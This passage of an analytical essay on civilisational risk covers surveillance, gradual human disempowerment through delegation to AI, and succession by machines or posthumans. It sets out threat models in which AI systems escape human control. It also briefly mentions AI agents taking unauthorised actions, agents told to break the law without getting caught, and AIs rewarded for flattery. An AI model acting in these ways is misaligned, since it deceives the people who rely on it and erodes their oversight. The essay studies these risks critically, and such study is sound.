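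The nuclear record supports both sides. Treaties and controls have helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. Yet the superpowers had amassed 70,000 warheads by the peak of the Cold War, and decades of negotiation brought only limited disarmament, although everyone accepted that the danger was real.

A civilisation also can't choose to avoid a danger it doesn't know about. Nielsen imagines a planet whose deserts are made of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating, under an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out most flames. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so the first chemist to make a hot enough spark might set the deserts alight. The example shows how a civilisation could be in danger without any warning from its history. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, though, and the example isn't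 evidence that Earth has a similar weakness.

### Fragility lowers the damage required

A misuse catastrophe doesn't require a fragile society. A disease that killed most people would devastate even a country of self-sufficient farms, and enough nuclear explosions would ruin cities even if their power grids had perfect backups. Cheap energy and simple administration would not help much either. Bostrom's hypothesis differs in this way from both Tainter's argument and Manheim's.

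Fragility would still make collapse more likely, because smaller attacks would be enough to cause it. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* allows that disrupting critical infrastructure could end a technical civilisation. Networks that depend on each other, like power stations and the computers that control them, can shut down completely after damage that a single network would survive. An attacker who knew which nodes mattered most could probably shut them down with even less damage.

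Suppose that attacks become ten times rarer for each tenfold increase in the number of people they kill. A robust society collapses only if an attack kills at least a billion people, which happens once in 1,000 years on average. A fragile society collapses after 100 million deaths, because too few people are left to run the farms and power stations. Attacks that large happen once in 100 years on average, so the fragile society's risk of collapse over a century is 63 percent, compared with 9.5 percent for the robust one, even though both face the same attackers and weapons. Spare parts, food stores and power stations that can run alone would therefore protect people against deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

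### Catastrophe or tyranny

Bostrom doubts that the world could stop technological development altogether, or change human motives enough to remove the apocalyptic residual. He therefore thinks general protection would require states that can intercept almost anyone preparing mass destruction, and some form of global governance that can restrain states. Better policing alone wouldn't prevent a nuclear first strike, and by strengthening states it might make wars between them worse.

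Nick Bostrom illustrates extreme policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output.

False alarms would be a serious problem. If one person in a million is plotting an attack, there are about 8,000 plotters in the world. A system that judges 99.9 percent of people correctly would also flag about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support locking up 100 innocent people per plotter. Even that ratio would require a system that wrongly flags at most one innocent person in 10,000.

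A government with these powers could also use them to keep itself in office. Bostrom acknowledges that they could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government might never allow experiments with alternatives. A bad world government would face no rival or neighbouring states, and its people could not flee abroad, as people under bad regimes sometimes can today. Daniel Schmachtenberger, who lectures on global risks, argues for an alternative to both catastrophe and oppressive control, in which people restrain dangerous technology without giving any central power that much control over them.

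Whether surveillance is worth accepting depends partly on the size of each risk. Suppose that without surveillance the yearly risk of devastation is 1 percent, and that surveillance reduces it to 0.1 percent but adds a 0.5 percent yearly risk of permanent tyranny. Without surveillance, the chance of devastation within a century is 63 percent. With it, the chance that devastation comes first is about 8 percent, and the chance that tyranny comes first is about 38 percent. The total is lower, but a society might recover from the loss of 15 percent of its people, whereas it could not recover from a permanent tyranny. Because Bostrom sets his threshold for devastation so far below extinction, he needs to show that surveillance isn't worse than the devastation it is meant to prevent. He doesn't claim to have shown this, and says that the overall balance depends on matters outside his paper.

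He replies that a surveillance system might take years to build, while a dangerous discovery could spread within days, so waiting for clear evidence could be too late. A state could build the system and leave it mostly unused, though he admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to activate it. He adds that building a system carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. As a safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each use of the data.

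Nielsen asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees of liberty. He is encouraged that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, yet seems to do people relatively little harm. But Apple has competitors and must obey the law, and a worldwide security service might escape both constraints. A guarantee would also have to bind future governments that control the machines, the police and perhaps the courts.

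Narrower controls carry less of this danger. Bostrom suggests background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that fewer people need their own synthesis machines. The United States has recently imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Such measures cover only known dangers and would do nothing against easy nukes, but they address the most plausible current route to a type 1 catastrophe without monitoring everyone.

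The full system would also add another costly layer to an already complex society, and people would find it hard to remove once their safety depended on it. Since no human staff could watch eight billion recordings at once, software would have to decide which people the officers looked at.

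## How complexity leads people to hand control to machines

The officials running Bostrom's Panopticon would depend on software whether or not anyone wanted machines to have power. Several writers think a complex society could lose control to its machines in much the same way. People would hand over one decision after another, each time for a good reason, until they could no longer take them back. The argument has five steps:

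- Systems grow too complex for the people who run them to understand.
- Machines make better decisions about these systems than people do.
- Competition punishes anyone who refuses to let machines decide.
- People lose the skills and institutions they would need to manage without machines.
- Withdrawal then costs so much that nobody attempts it.

If any of these steps fails, the handover should stop or at least stay reversible.

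### From Butler to Bill Joy

Samuel Butler raised this idea before computers existed. His *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, compared machines to a new and fast-evolving form of life. Butler thought people were becoming more subservient to machines every day, because more of them spent their lives tending machines. In a passage that The Marginalian (2022) quotes, he acknowledged that machines also depended on people, since they couldn't yet reproduce without human help. He called, at least half in jest, for people to destroy every machine. He wrote that if they replied that this was impossible, that would prove they were already enslaved.

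In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms where a worldwide Machine supplies their food, air and conversation. Each attendant knows one small part of the Machine, and nobody understands the whole.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the argument to a wide audience with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He traces his unease to a meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, and one passage troubled Joy before he noticed that it was a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people.

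Kaczynski expected that as society's problems became more complex, people would let machines make more of the decisions, because the machines' decisions would bring better results. Eventually the decisions needed to keep the system running would be too complex for humans to make. Machines would then be in effective control, although people wouldn't have surrendered power deliberately and machines wouldn't have seized it. People couldn't switch the machines off, because they would depend on them so heavily that doing so would amount to suicide.

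Joy himself mostly feared destructive technologies that copy themselves, as The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) pointed out. Kaczynski's passage contains nearly all of the five steps but gives no evidence for any of them.

### Why managers fall behind

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had worked out some of the theory behind the first step in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He studied regulators, such as thermostats and managers, which keep a system in a good state while disturbances push it out of that state. Suppose there are *D* possible disturbances and the regulator has *R* possible responses. Suppose also that under any single response, different disturbances lead to different results. The number of possible results is then at least

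*D*/*R*

If a control room has 3 responses to 12 kinds of fault, the operators can't reduce the possible results to fewer than 4. To reach the same good result every time, they need 12 responses. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. As a system gains parts, it can go wrong in more ways, so its regulator needs more responses.

Yaneer Bar-Yam applies similar reasoning to organisations. In an idealised hierarchy, departments coordinate only through the managers above them. Anything the whole organisation does together must therefore pass through one person at the top, so it can't be more complex than that person can handle. This works for an army marching in step or a factory that makes one product. It fails when the work of coordination is too complex for the managers, for instance when a hundred departments must constantly adjust to one another.

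However, Ashby's formula assumes that each disturbance needs its own response, although one response can often deal with many. A full grain store, for example, helps against drought, flood and blockade. People can also make a system simpler to run by dividing it into parts that rarely affect each other, as Simon's watchmaker did.

Bar-Yam expected decisions to pass from hierarchies to networks of people, and his theory doesn't show that machines have to take over from managers. Thousands of farmers, merchants and bakers have fed large cities for centuries without anyone directing the whole supply. Machines are an attractive alternative because they can consider more possibilities than a person, and a company can add more of them cheaply.

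An AI system needs supervision, but it can do far more things than a supervisor could respond to individually. A supervisor with an off switch needs only two responses, letting the machine run or stopping it, because stopping it has the same result whatever it was doing wrong. This is enough as long as the supervisor recognises bad behaviour in time and people can live without the machine. If they come to depend on it too much to switch it off, they lose their simplest means of control.

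### Better decisions and competition

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* illustrates how the next two steps could work. A financial firm does well with AI traders, so its competitors adopt them too. Later a company's board overrules its AI and the share price drops, because the AI had the better strategy. Nobody in the story feels that they are losing power, at least at first, because the early adopters succeed.

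The best recent evidence on delegation in a real workplace comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double, within a year, the number of code changes each engineer completed. The company reached the target only in the tenth month, when AI tools were writing about 90 percent of the changes.

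People normally check each other's changes before the company adopts them. The number of changes grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The company used automated reviewers for most of the extra checking.

| Share of changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
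| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

After the company set a target for output, there were about 310 changes for every 100 before. At least one person reviewed about 211 of these, up from about 89, but the number that no second person looked at rose from about 11 to about 99. Because of the target, much of the checking passed to machines.

The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, and so did the rate of follow-up fixes. This is evidence that quality didn't suddenly drop, though He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and are weak evidence of how easy the code will be to maintain. They also call the company an unusually favourable case, because it paid for unlimited use of AI tools.

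After adopting AI, developers in the study completed about 44 percent more changes in code collections created since 2022, but only about 12 percent more in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. This counts against the idea that people delegate most where systems are hardest to understand, because old code is often the hardest to follow. Its original developers have left and others have since patched it. The newer collections also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference. Still, if AI helps least with old and tangled systems, complexity alone won't make people hand them over to machines.

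The evidence for competitive pressure is mixed. Some employers do press their staff to use AI, and He and colleagues mention that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. At the company they studied, though, output barely changed when the target was announced. It rose as each developer started using AI and gained experience with it. There is less evidence of pressure between firms. Most executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite had seen no productivity gain from AI, so their firms probably wouldn't have fallen behind without it.

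*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, argues that competition will first involve teams of humans and AI assistants, before machines work alone. If the more efficient teams are also those in which people let the AI's values shape the work, economically important work could drift away from human values while humans still nominally do it.

### The people left in charge

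Many plans for safe automation keep a human in charge to step in when something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is difficult in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate, including handling emergencies. The operator also has to check that the machine works properly, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator does.

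Even motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a screen where almost nothing happens. Operators' skills also fade without practice, yet they have to take over when conditions are abnormal and they need those skills most. Bainbridge also noted that the first automated plants might be safer than later ones, because their operators had once run the plant by hand and the next generation wouldn't have that experience.

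Air France flight 447 was an accident of this kind. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched off. The aircraft could still fly, but the crew pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. It fell into the sea about four minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

Doctors may lose skills in the same way. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics may explain some of the drop.

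Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise in simulators, as airline pilots do. These remedies work while experienced people are still there to teach and employers are willing to pay for skills that workers seldom use. Like other kinds of resilience, such practice may be worth the money for society as a whole but not for the firm that pays for it.

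Skills can also decline for reasons other than AI. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* reports that the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19 percent in 2017 to 28 percent in 2023, mostly before chatbots were widely used. It argues that societies with weak education and institutions will come to depend on AI faster and be less able to notice that anything has gone wrong.

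### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from single workplaces to whole societies. It describes how humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI system ever sought power. The paper observes that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, and attributes this only partly to elections and consumer choice. These systems also need people to function, so those who run them can't neglect people too badly.

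Firms need workers, so they pay wages. Workers spend those wages, so firms make what workers want to buy. Workers can also resign or refuse to do something they think is wrong. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others, often ones that required more thinking. If AI could do nearly all the thinking too, and more cheaply, most people would have no comparable work to move to. Their wages would fall, and firms would produce more for whoever still had money, including other firms that want computing power and electricity. Employers who saw this coming would have less reason to train people, which would make machines an even better choice.

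States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police, so a population has some power even without fair elections. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 failed partly because Soviet troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A government that collected most of its revenue from AI companies and used machines for administration and policing would need much less cooperation from its citizens.

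Culture also depends on people, because beliefs and customs spread from person to person, and ones that ruin the people who hold them tend to die out. The Shakers, a Christian movement that required celibacy, had thousands of members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. If AI systems write most of the stories, choose who sees them and keep people company, a set of ideas could keep spreading no matter how badly it served the people who adopted it.

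Losses in one system would also make it harder to defend the others. People who lose economic power can normally turn to politics, as workers did when they won shorter hours through unions and votes. But companies that have grown rich by replacing workers can spend more on lobbying, and a government that depends on their taxes has reason to listen. AI-made media could also persuade the public that the change is harmless or inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be effectively irreversible. It might end in human extinction, because people need a lot of land and energy to live, and machines could put both to other uses.

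*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this process starts with culture, because culture gives people the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It claims that recommendation algorithms on social media have already changed election results, but the work it cites dates from 2014 and so offers little evidence about what the algorithms did afterwards. The case for culture as the starting point remains speculative. The overall argument by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't depend on it, since people could start losing influence in the economy, culture or the state.

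Oil-rich states are a partial test of the claim about governments. Several of them take little tax from their citizens and give them little say. Norway, however, was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. Institutions built while a state depended on its citizens can apparently survive a large new source of income. But Norway still needs its workers, soldiers and taxpayers, so oil was a much milder test than full automation would be.

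### Property and votes

People might keep their influence after they lose their jobs, because they would still own property. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique, argues that if AIs earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn money, governments can tax it at more than 50 percent and give the proceeds to people. Human buyers would still decide which films and books succeed, even if machines made them all.

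Suppose AIs come to own 1 percent of all capital and reinvest everything they earn, so their capital grows by 5 percent a year. People spend some of their income, so their capital grows by 3 percent a year.

| Years | Share of capital that AIs own | Human wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 100 | 6.5% | 19 times |
| 200 | 32% | 369 times |
| 300 | 76% | about 7,100 times |

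In this example, people lose most of their relative power, but this takes centuries and they grow enormously rich in the meantime. A 40 percent tax on the AIs' income would reduce their growth to 3 percent and stop their share from rising. So ownership could protect people for a very long time if the state enforces their property rights and collects the tax. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues applies to this condition, because a state that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to do either.

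People can also own something without controlling it. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares human owners to eighteenth-century aristocrats, who could keep their estates and titles while power passed to people who ran factories and banks. Human shareholders who let AIs make every investment might collect dividends for generations and have no real say in what their companies do.

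The right to vote can outlast work too. Retired people no longer produce much, but they have great political influence in most democracies. This precedent is encouraging, but their position rests partly on the support of younger people, who expect to retire one day themselves. Machines would have no such reason to protect people who don't work. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a possible future in which elections continue but representatives merely approve what algorithms recommend. Votes may also have less influence than they appear to. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002, and concluded that when a majority disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, it generally lost. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*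 uses their result to question whether the state served most people well even when it needed them.

These objections and replies point to a narrower danger than the one in the title of Kulveit and colleagues' paper. If property and political office keep their value while labour loses it, the people who own the AI companies or govern the leading states will keep their power. This is the main conclusion of *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which also guesses that, if engineers can get AI to do what its users want, a loss of power by all humans is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power among a few or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The reasoning behind this guess is good. Nobody has explained convincingly why a few dozen very powerful people with truthful AI advisers would let all their power slip away. Most people could still lose their influence, and having other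 humans in control would be little comfort to them.

### Loyal machines and incomplete understanding

Delegation can also make people more powerful. A patient who relies on a good surgeon has more control over her health than one who operates on herself. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that if AI systems reliably pursue what people want, it could be a grave mistake not to let those systems make decisions. Everyone could have an AI adviser that explained what was happening and represented their interests in politics. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, treats it as an open question what else must be true for a gain in AI power to disempower humans.

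But even if two rival states each have a loyal AI assistant that helps them to win, both may end up in an arms race that neither wanted. Competition causes this problem, and better assistants could make it worse. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thezvi considers this a major part of the danger even in worlds that survive the more dramatic risks from AI. The assistants could also help the rivals negotiate, which seems feasible between a few governments and companies that deal with each other repeatedly, but much less so between millions of firms and individuals.

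A different objection is that humans never had control. Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) points out that any one person has almost no bargaining power against the rest of society, yet society rarely gangs up on individuals, because other people don't collude that well. AIs in China and America probably won't collude either, so checks and balances should persist. This is a good reply to fears of a united machine takeover but a weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument doesn't depend on collusion. Hand-loom weavers, for example, lost their livelihoods in the nineteenth century without any conspiracy against them, because cloth from power looms was cheaper.

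Nobody has ever understood a whole economy or even a large company, but somebody knew each piece well enough to repair it. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the developer who submitted a change may still have understood it, even if AI wrote it and no colleague checked it. The important threshold comes when no living person understands some of the essential parts. Companies could watch for it by asking, for each critical program, who could fix it without AI. If nobody could, that would be much more worrying than a rising share of AI-written code.

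### Taking control back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. By this definition, depending on machines does not by itself make people permanently disempowered, though they could become so even while keeping the formal right to decide.

In 2026 AI companies showed that they could still stop some of their systems. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The pauses followed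 several incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised actions.

These decisions are good evidence that competition doesn't yet make stopping impossible, since both companies stopped during an expensive race. But stopping a training run is about the easiest kind of withdrawal, because hospitals and power grids don't depend on a model that is still in training. The first pauses were also short. A harder test would be for a government to switch off an AI system that had run its tax office for ten years.

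How hard it would be to stop relying on an AI depends on what people kept. If a tax office still had experienced staff and usable records, it might work slowly for a few months and then recover. If it had dismissed its staff and redesigned the tax code around what the AI could handle, officials might have to write a simpler code before they could collect anything. Withdrawal therefore becomes harder gradually, and people can slow this at any point by keeping some ability to do the work themselves.

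People may also resist long before the last step. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including only the feedback that makes matters worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe without strikes, new political parties or serious conflict. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause upheaval, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank by making customers rush to withdraw their money. Countries might also adopt AI at different speeds, so that some could learn from others' mistakes.

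Jedlička is right that people will react, and a slow process gives them time to do so, but they may not react to the right things. Sahoo expects governments to rush to help whichever industry is visibly collapsing, while the slower loss of human influence gets little attention. Resistance could also push a country's rulers to rely even more on machines, because machines don't go on strike. So likely resistance makes a smooth decline less plausible, but it doesn't show that the resistance will succeed.

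### Sturdier, or a single point of failure?

In Forster's story, the Machine contains a Mending Apparatus that repairs everything else. The music develops a fault, and then the bath water begins to smell. People complain, then get used to the faults. Eventually they learn that the Mending Apparatus needs mending, but nobody knows how to do it. The Machine stops, and the people underground die. Here, handing over control leads to collapse without any hostility from the machine.

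But automation often makes systems safer. Passenger flights have far fewer fatal accidents than they did in the 1970s, and automatic systems are a large part of the reason, even though they made an accident like that of flight 447 possible. AI managers might also detect dependencies that people miss, such as the Japanese pigment factory that supplied so many car makers. In the Iberian blackout, operators ran out of time to switch on equipment by hand. A faster automatic system might have prevented the blackout.

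Suppose human operators run a city's water supply. It fails ten times a year and they take about a day to restore it each time, so residents lose about 10 days of water. With machines in charge, it fails only once a year. If the staff can still take over and restore it in a day, residents lose 1 day. If nobody remembers how to run it and the repair takes a month, they lose 30 days. Since the machines make failures ten times rarer, they reduce the total loss only if recovery takes less than ten times as long as before.

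If every city uses the same AI system, they may all lose their water supply on the same day, just as the computers running CrowdStrike's software failed together. Using several suppliers would help, but probably less than it seems, because different AI models are trained on much of the same text and often have similar weaknesses. A model reviewing another's code may therefore miss the mistakes the other tends to make. People are slower and also make plenty of mistakes, but many of them are different from the machines' mistakes. That is a reason to keep some human reviewers even after machines become better at the job on average.

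Machine management is therefore likely to make a society better able to withstand ordinary faults but more vulnerable to failures of the machines themselves. The risk is greatest where one system manages many services and the staff who used to run them have gone. A water company can check whether it can still operate without the machines by running its pumps by hand for a few days each year, though this costs money and reduces efficiency.

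## Replacement by machines or posthumans

People can lose control to machines without being replaced by them. A city that can't run its water supply without machines, for example, is still full of people. *Alignment and Succession*, an essay on the thinkers who welcome such futures, similarly distinguishes the view that humans shouldn't steer the future from the view that a universe with only AIs in it could be better than ours.

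Machines would also need more abilities to replace people than to control them. Machines that controlled people could still rely on them to mine copper and repair power lines, but machines that replaced people would have to build and maintain themselves. As in Butler's day, no machine can yet do this without human help. The successors that Treder imagined could come from altering human bodies, copying human minds or building new minds, and progress on these has been very uneven.

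### Altering human bodies

Yacobi (2019), in *The Fading of Human Civilization*, expects people to turn into posthumans so slowly that hardly anyone notices. Each step prolongs life, relieves pain or improves thinking, so people welcome it, and their idea of what is acceptable shifts a little. He thinks a different kind of being could exist within several centuries. He offers no data, but judging by the technology so far, he is probably right that the change will be slow.

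Some companies already rank IVF embryos by genetic scores for traits such as intelligence. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring embryo would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average. Even if parents could repeat that gain in full every generation, a rise of 30 points would take 12 generations, or about 300 years. More accurate scores would shorten this. Making human eggs from stem cells would also shorten it, because a laboratory could then breed several generations of embryos in the time it takes to raise one child. By 2025 biologists had bred mice from eggs made from stem cells, but they had not done the same with humans.

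Human-machine hybrids are at a similar stage. Brain implants mostly restore abilities that patients have lost. In 2023 a team at Stanford reported that implants let a woman who had lost her speech to motor neurone disease communicate at 62 words a minute by decoding her attempts to talk. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160. Few healthy people would accept brain surgery for an implant unless it worked much better than their own voice and hands.

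The human body is also a complex system that nobody designed and nobody fully understands. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, observe that attempts to enhance such systems often fail or backfire. If a change would be so beneficial, why haven't people already evolved it? *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008) offers a method for finding changes for which this question has a good answer. One such answer is that conditions have changed. A brain that used more energy would have endangered ancestors who often went hungry, but it would do little harm to people with plenty of food. This leaves plenty of room for improvement, but researchers would have to test each change on people, whose eighty-year lifespans would make testing slow.

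### Copying human minds

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a world of copied minds, which he calls "ems" (short for emulations) and Bostrom calls uploads. Making an em requires a scan fine enough to record every relevant brain cell and connection, a model of how each type of cell responds to signals, and a computer that can run the result at a reasonable cost. Engineers could copy a brain this way without knowing how thinking works.

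Hanson's main argument is that copying ems would drive down wages. Suppose an em costs $2 an hour to run and employers pay $20 for its work. Anyone who owns computers can profit by making another copy, and people will keep doing so until competition pushes the wage down to nearly $2. Humans can't live on that, so they would need savings, pensions or charity. Employers would mostly copy the best workers, and Hanson expects the great majority of ems to descend from fewer than a thousand people. He thinks a typical em would run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain and that the economy might double every month or so. The era could last only a year or two for humans, though many ems would experience it as a thousand years or more.

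Neuroscience is a long way from simulating a human brain. Biologists published the wiring of a tiny worm's 302 neurons in 1986, and almost forty years later nobody had a simulation that reproduced everything the worm does. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but it doesn't fully show how strongly they affect each other or how chemicals in the brain change those effects. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, more than 600,000 times as many.

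Hanson assumed that brain emulation would arrive before other kinds of human-level AI. This now looks unlikely, because AI has advanced much further than emulation. But his argument about wages depends only on employers being able to copy workers cheaply, so it applies to AI as well.

### Machines as descendants

The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to inherit civilisation without anyone copying brains. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described them as descendants of humanity that would carry on its culture instead of its genes. He wrote that our genes "have finally outsmarted themselves", in a passage quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*.

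Moravec also imagined a way for people to join the machines. A robot surgeon removes a patient's brain layer by layer and replaces each layer with a simulation, while the patient, still awake, checks that nothing feels different. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, treats the promise to free the mind from the body as a techno-utopian dream. The operation depends on the same unsolved neuroscience as Hanson's ems. The patient's reports might also be weak evidence that the procedure had worked, because an accurate simulation would report that everything felt normal whether or not it felt anything.

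Artificial minds avoid that problem because engineers can train them without understanding or scanning a brain, and don't have to wait for a generation of children to grow up. This is why the route is so far ahead in 2026. Machines already do part of the research on their successors. But even a machine that did all of it would need people to build its power stations and chip factories, so Moravec's machines would have to take over the physical economy too.

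### Why the faster-growing kind takes over

Machines or posthumans could replace humans without anyone deciding that they should. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that if different kinds of minds compete, the kind that spreads fastest will eventually make up most of the population, even if we wouldn't want that.

In his first example, minds that run on computers hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient specialised programs, until a rich and complicated economy has no conscious beings in it. In his second, minds that spend time on music, jokes and friendship lose out to minds that only work. Humans may enjoy these activities partly because they once helped people show off their health and intelligence. Minds with an easier way to prove their abilities could do without them.

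Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies this reasoning to present-day AI development. He uses three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- Individuals differ from one another.
- Each generation resembles the one before it.
- Some variants spread faster than others.

None of these conditions requires genes. For example, web browsers changed in this way as users abandoned Internet Explorer and Microsoft later built a browser on the same technology as its rival Chrome. AI systems meet the conditions too. Companies adapt them for different jobs, engineers reuse old code, data and designs in new versions, and customers adopt some systems more than others.

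Hendrycks expects competition to favour AIs that spread at the expense of humans. If one company tells its AI agents never to break the law and another tells its agents not to get caught, the second company's agents have more options. They will therefore sometimes earn more, and other companies may copy them. Similarly, if a firm uses one AI that is easy to switch off and another that is so deeply built into its daily work that removing it would be a nuisance, the firm is more likely to still be using the second ten years later, even if neither AI has any wish to survive.

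A small advantage can be enough. Suppose 1 percent of AI systems belong to a variant that leaves 1 percent more copies per generation than the rest. After *n* generations, the ratio of that variant to the others is

(1/99) × 1.01^*n*

The variant makes up half the population when 1.01^*n* equals 99, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.01, or about 462 generations. After another 462 generations it makes up 99 percent. The time in years depends on the length of a generation.

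| Length of a generation | Time to grow from 1% to 50% with a 1% advantage | With a 10% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 11,500 years | 1,200 years |
| 1 year | 460 years | 48 years |
| 1 month | 38 years | 4 years |
| 1 week | 9 years | 11 months |
| 1 day | 15 months | 7 weeks |

Because human generations are long, a society has centuries to notice an unwelcome trend and respond. If generations lasted a month, a variant with a 10 percent advantage could go from rare to dominant within one parliamentary term. Hendrycks thinks AIs that redesign themselves could eventually go through many generations in minutes.

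A falling share means falling numbers only if the two populations compete for something limited. If there were room for only a billion systems in total, the slower variant would fall from 990 million to 500 million after 462 generations, and to 10 million after 924.

### Can people stop it?

Engineers and customers choose which AIs to copy, so AI development resembles dog breeding more than life in the wild. People turned wolves into animals that mostly do as they are told, although a dog that obeyed nobody might have done better in a forest. An equation by the biologist George Price, which Hendrycks cites, shows how this kind of choice can balance selection. If *z* is a trait, *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves and *W* is the average of *w*, then

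change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*W*

Here Cov is the covariance and E is the average across individuals. The first term is the effect of some individuals leaving more copies than others. The second is the effect of changes between an original and its copies, including changes that engineers make on purpose.

Suppose half of all AI agents break the law when they can get away with it. Companies make an average of 1.1 copies of each lawless agent and 0.9 copies of each law-abiding one, then retire the originals. The selection term in the Price equation is 0.05, so the lawless share rises from 50 to 55 percent. If engineers find and correct one in eleven of the lawless copies, the transmission term is −0.05, and the share stays at 50 percent. If they correct more, it falls. People can therefore resist the steady pressure of selection as long as they find the lawless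 copies quickly enough.

Finding them may be difficult. A breeder knows when a dog bites, but people often can't tell whether an AI is useful or only seems useful. Hendrycks points out that developers can end up rewarding flattery when they reward answers that people believe are right. He also argues that developers have repeatedly given up control for better performance. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that its programmers could read. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, was far stronger and much harder to inspect. But the training pauses of 2026 show that developers don't always choose performance.

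Hendrycks also uses "selfish" very broadly. An AI that takes over someone's job is often selfish in his sense, even if its owner asked it to do the work. A tractor that replaces farm workers would be selfish by the same standard. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his argument, also counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop smarter AIs that are harder to understand. Such a broad definition makes it easier to show that selection favours selfish machines, but that conclusion doesn't imply that most of them would deceive or harm anyone.

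Governments could weaken the competition. Bostrom thought that steering evolution in the long run would require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. Hendrycks likewise says that unprecedented global coordination could thwart natural selection among AIs. Narrower laws have had some success. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Births of gene-edited babies did not become common afterwards. But a similar law on AI would face much stronger resistance, because companies and armies expect to gain a great deal from AI, while few people stood to gain much from gene editing.

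Humans and machines might also coexist. Ants have done well alongside people, mostly because the two rarely need the same things. Machines don't need food or drinking water, but they do need energy and land, as people do. Horses fared worse than ants. American farms had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960, because tractors did the work more cheaply. This decline required no hostility toward the animals. The main difference is that people have property and votes, which could protect them as long as they retain both.

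### Those who welcome succession

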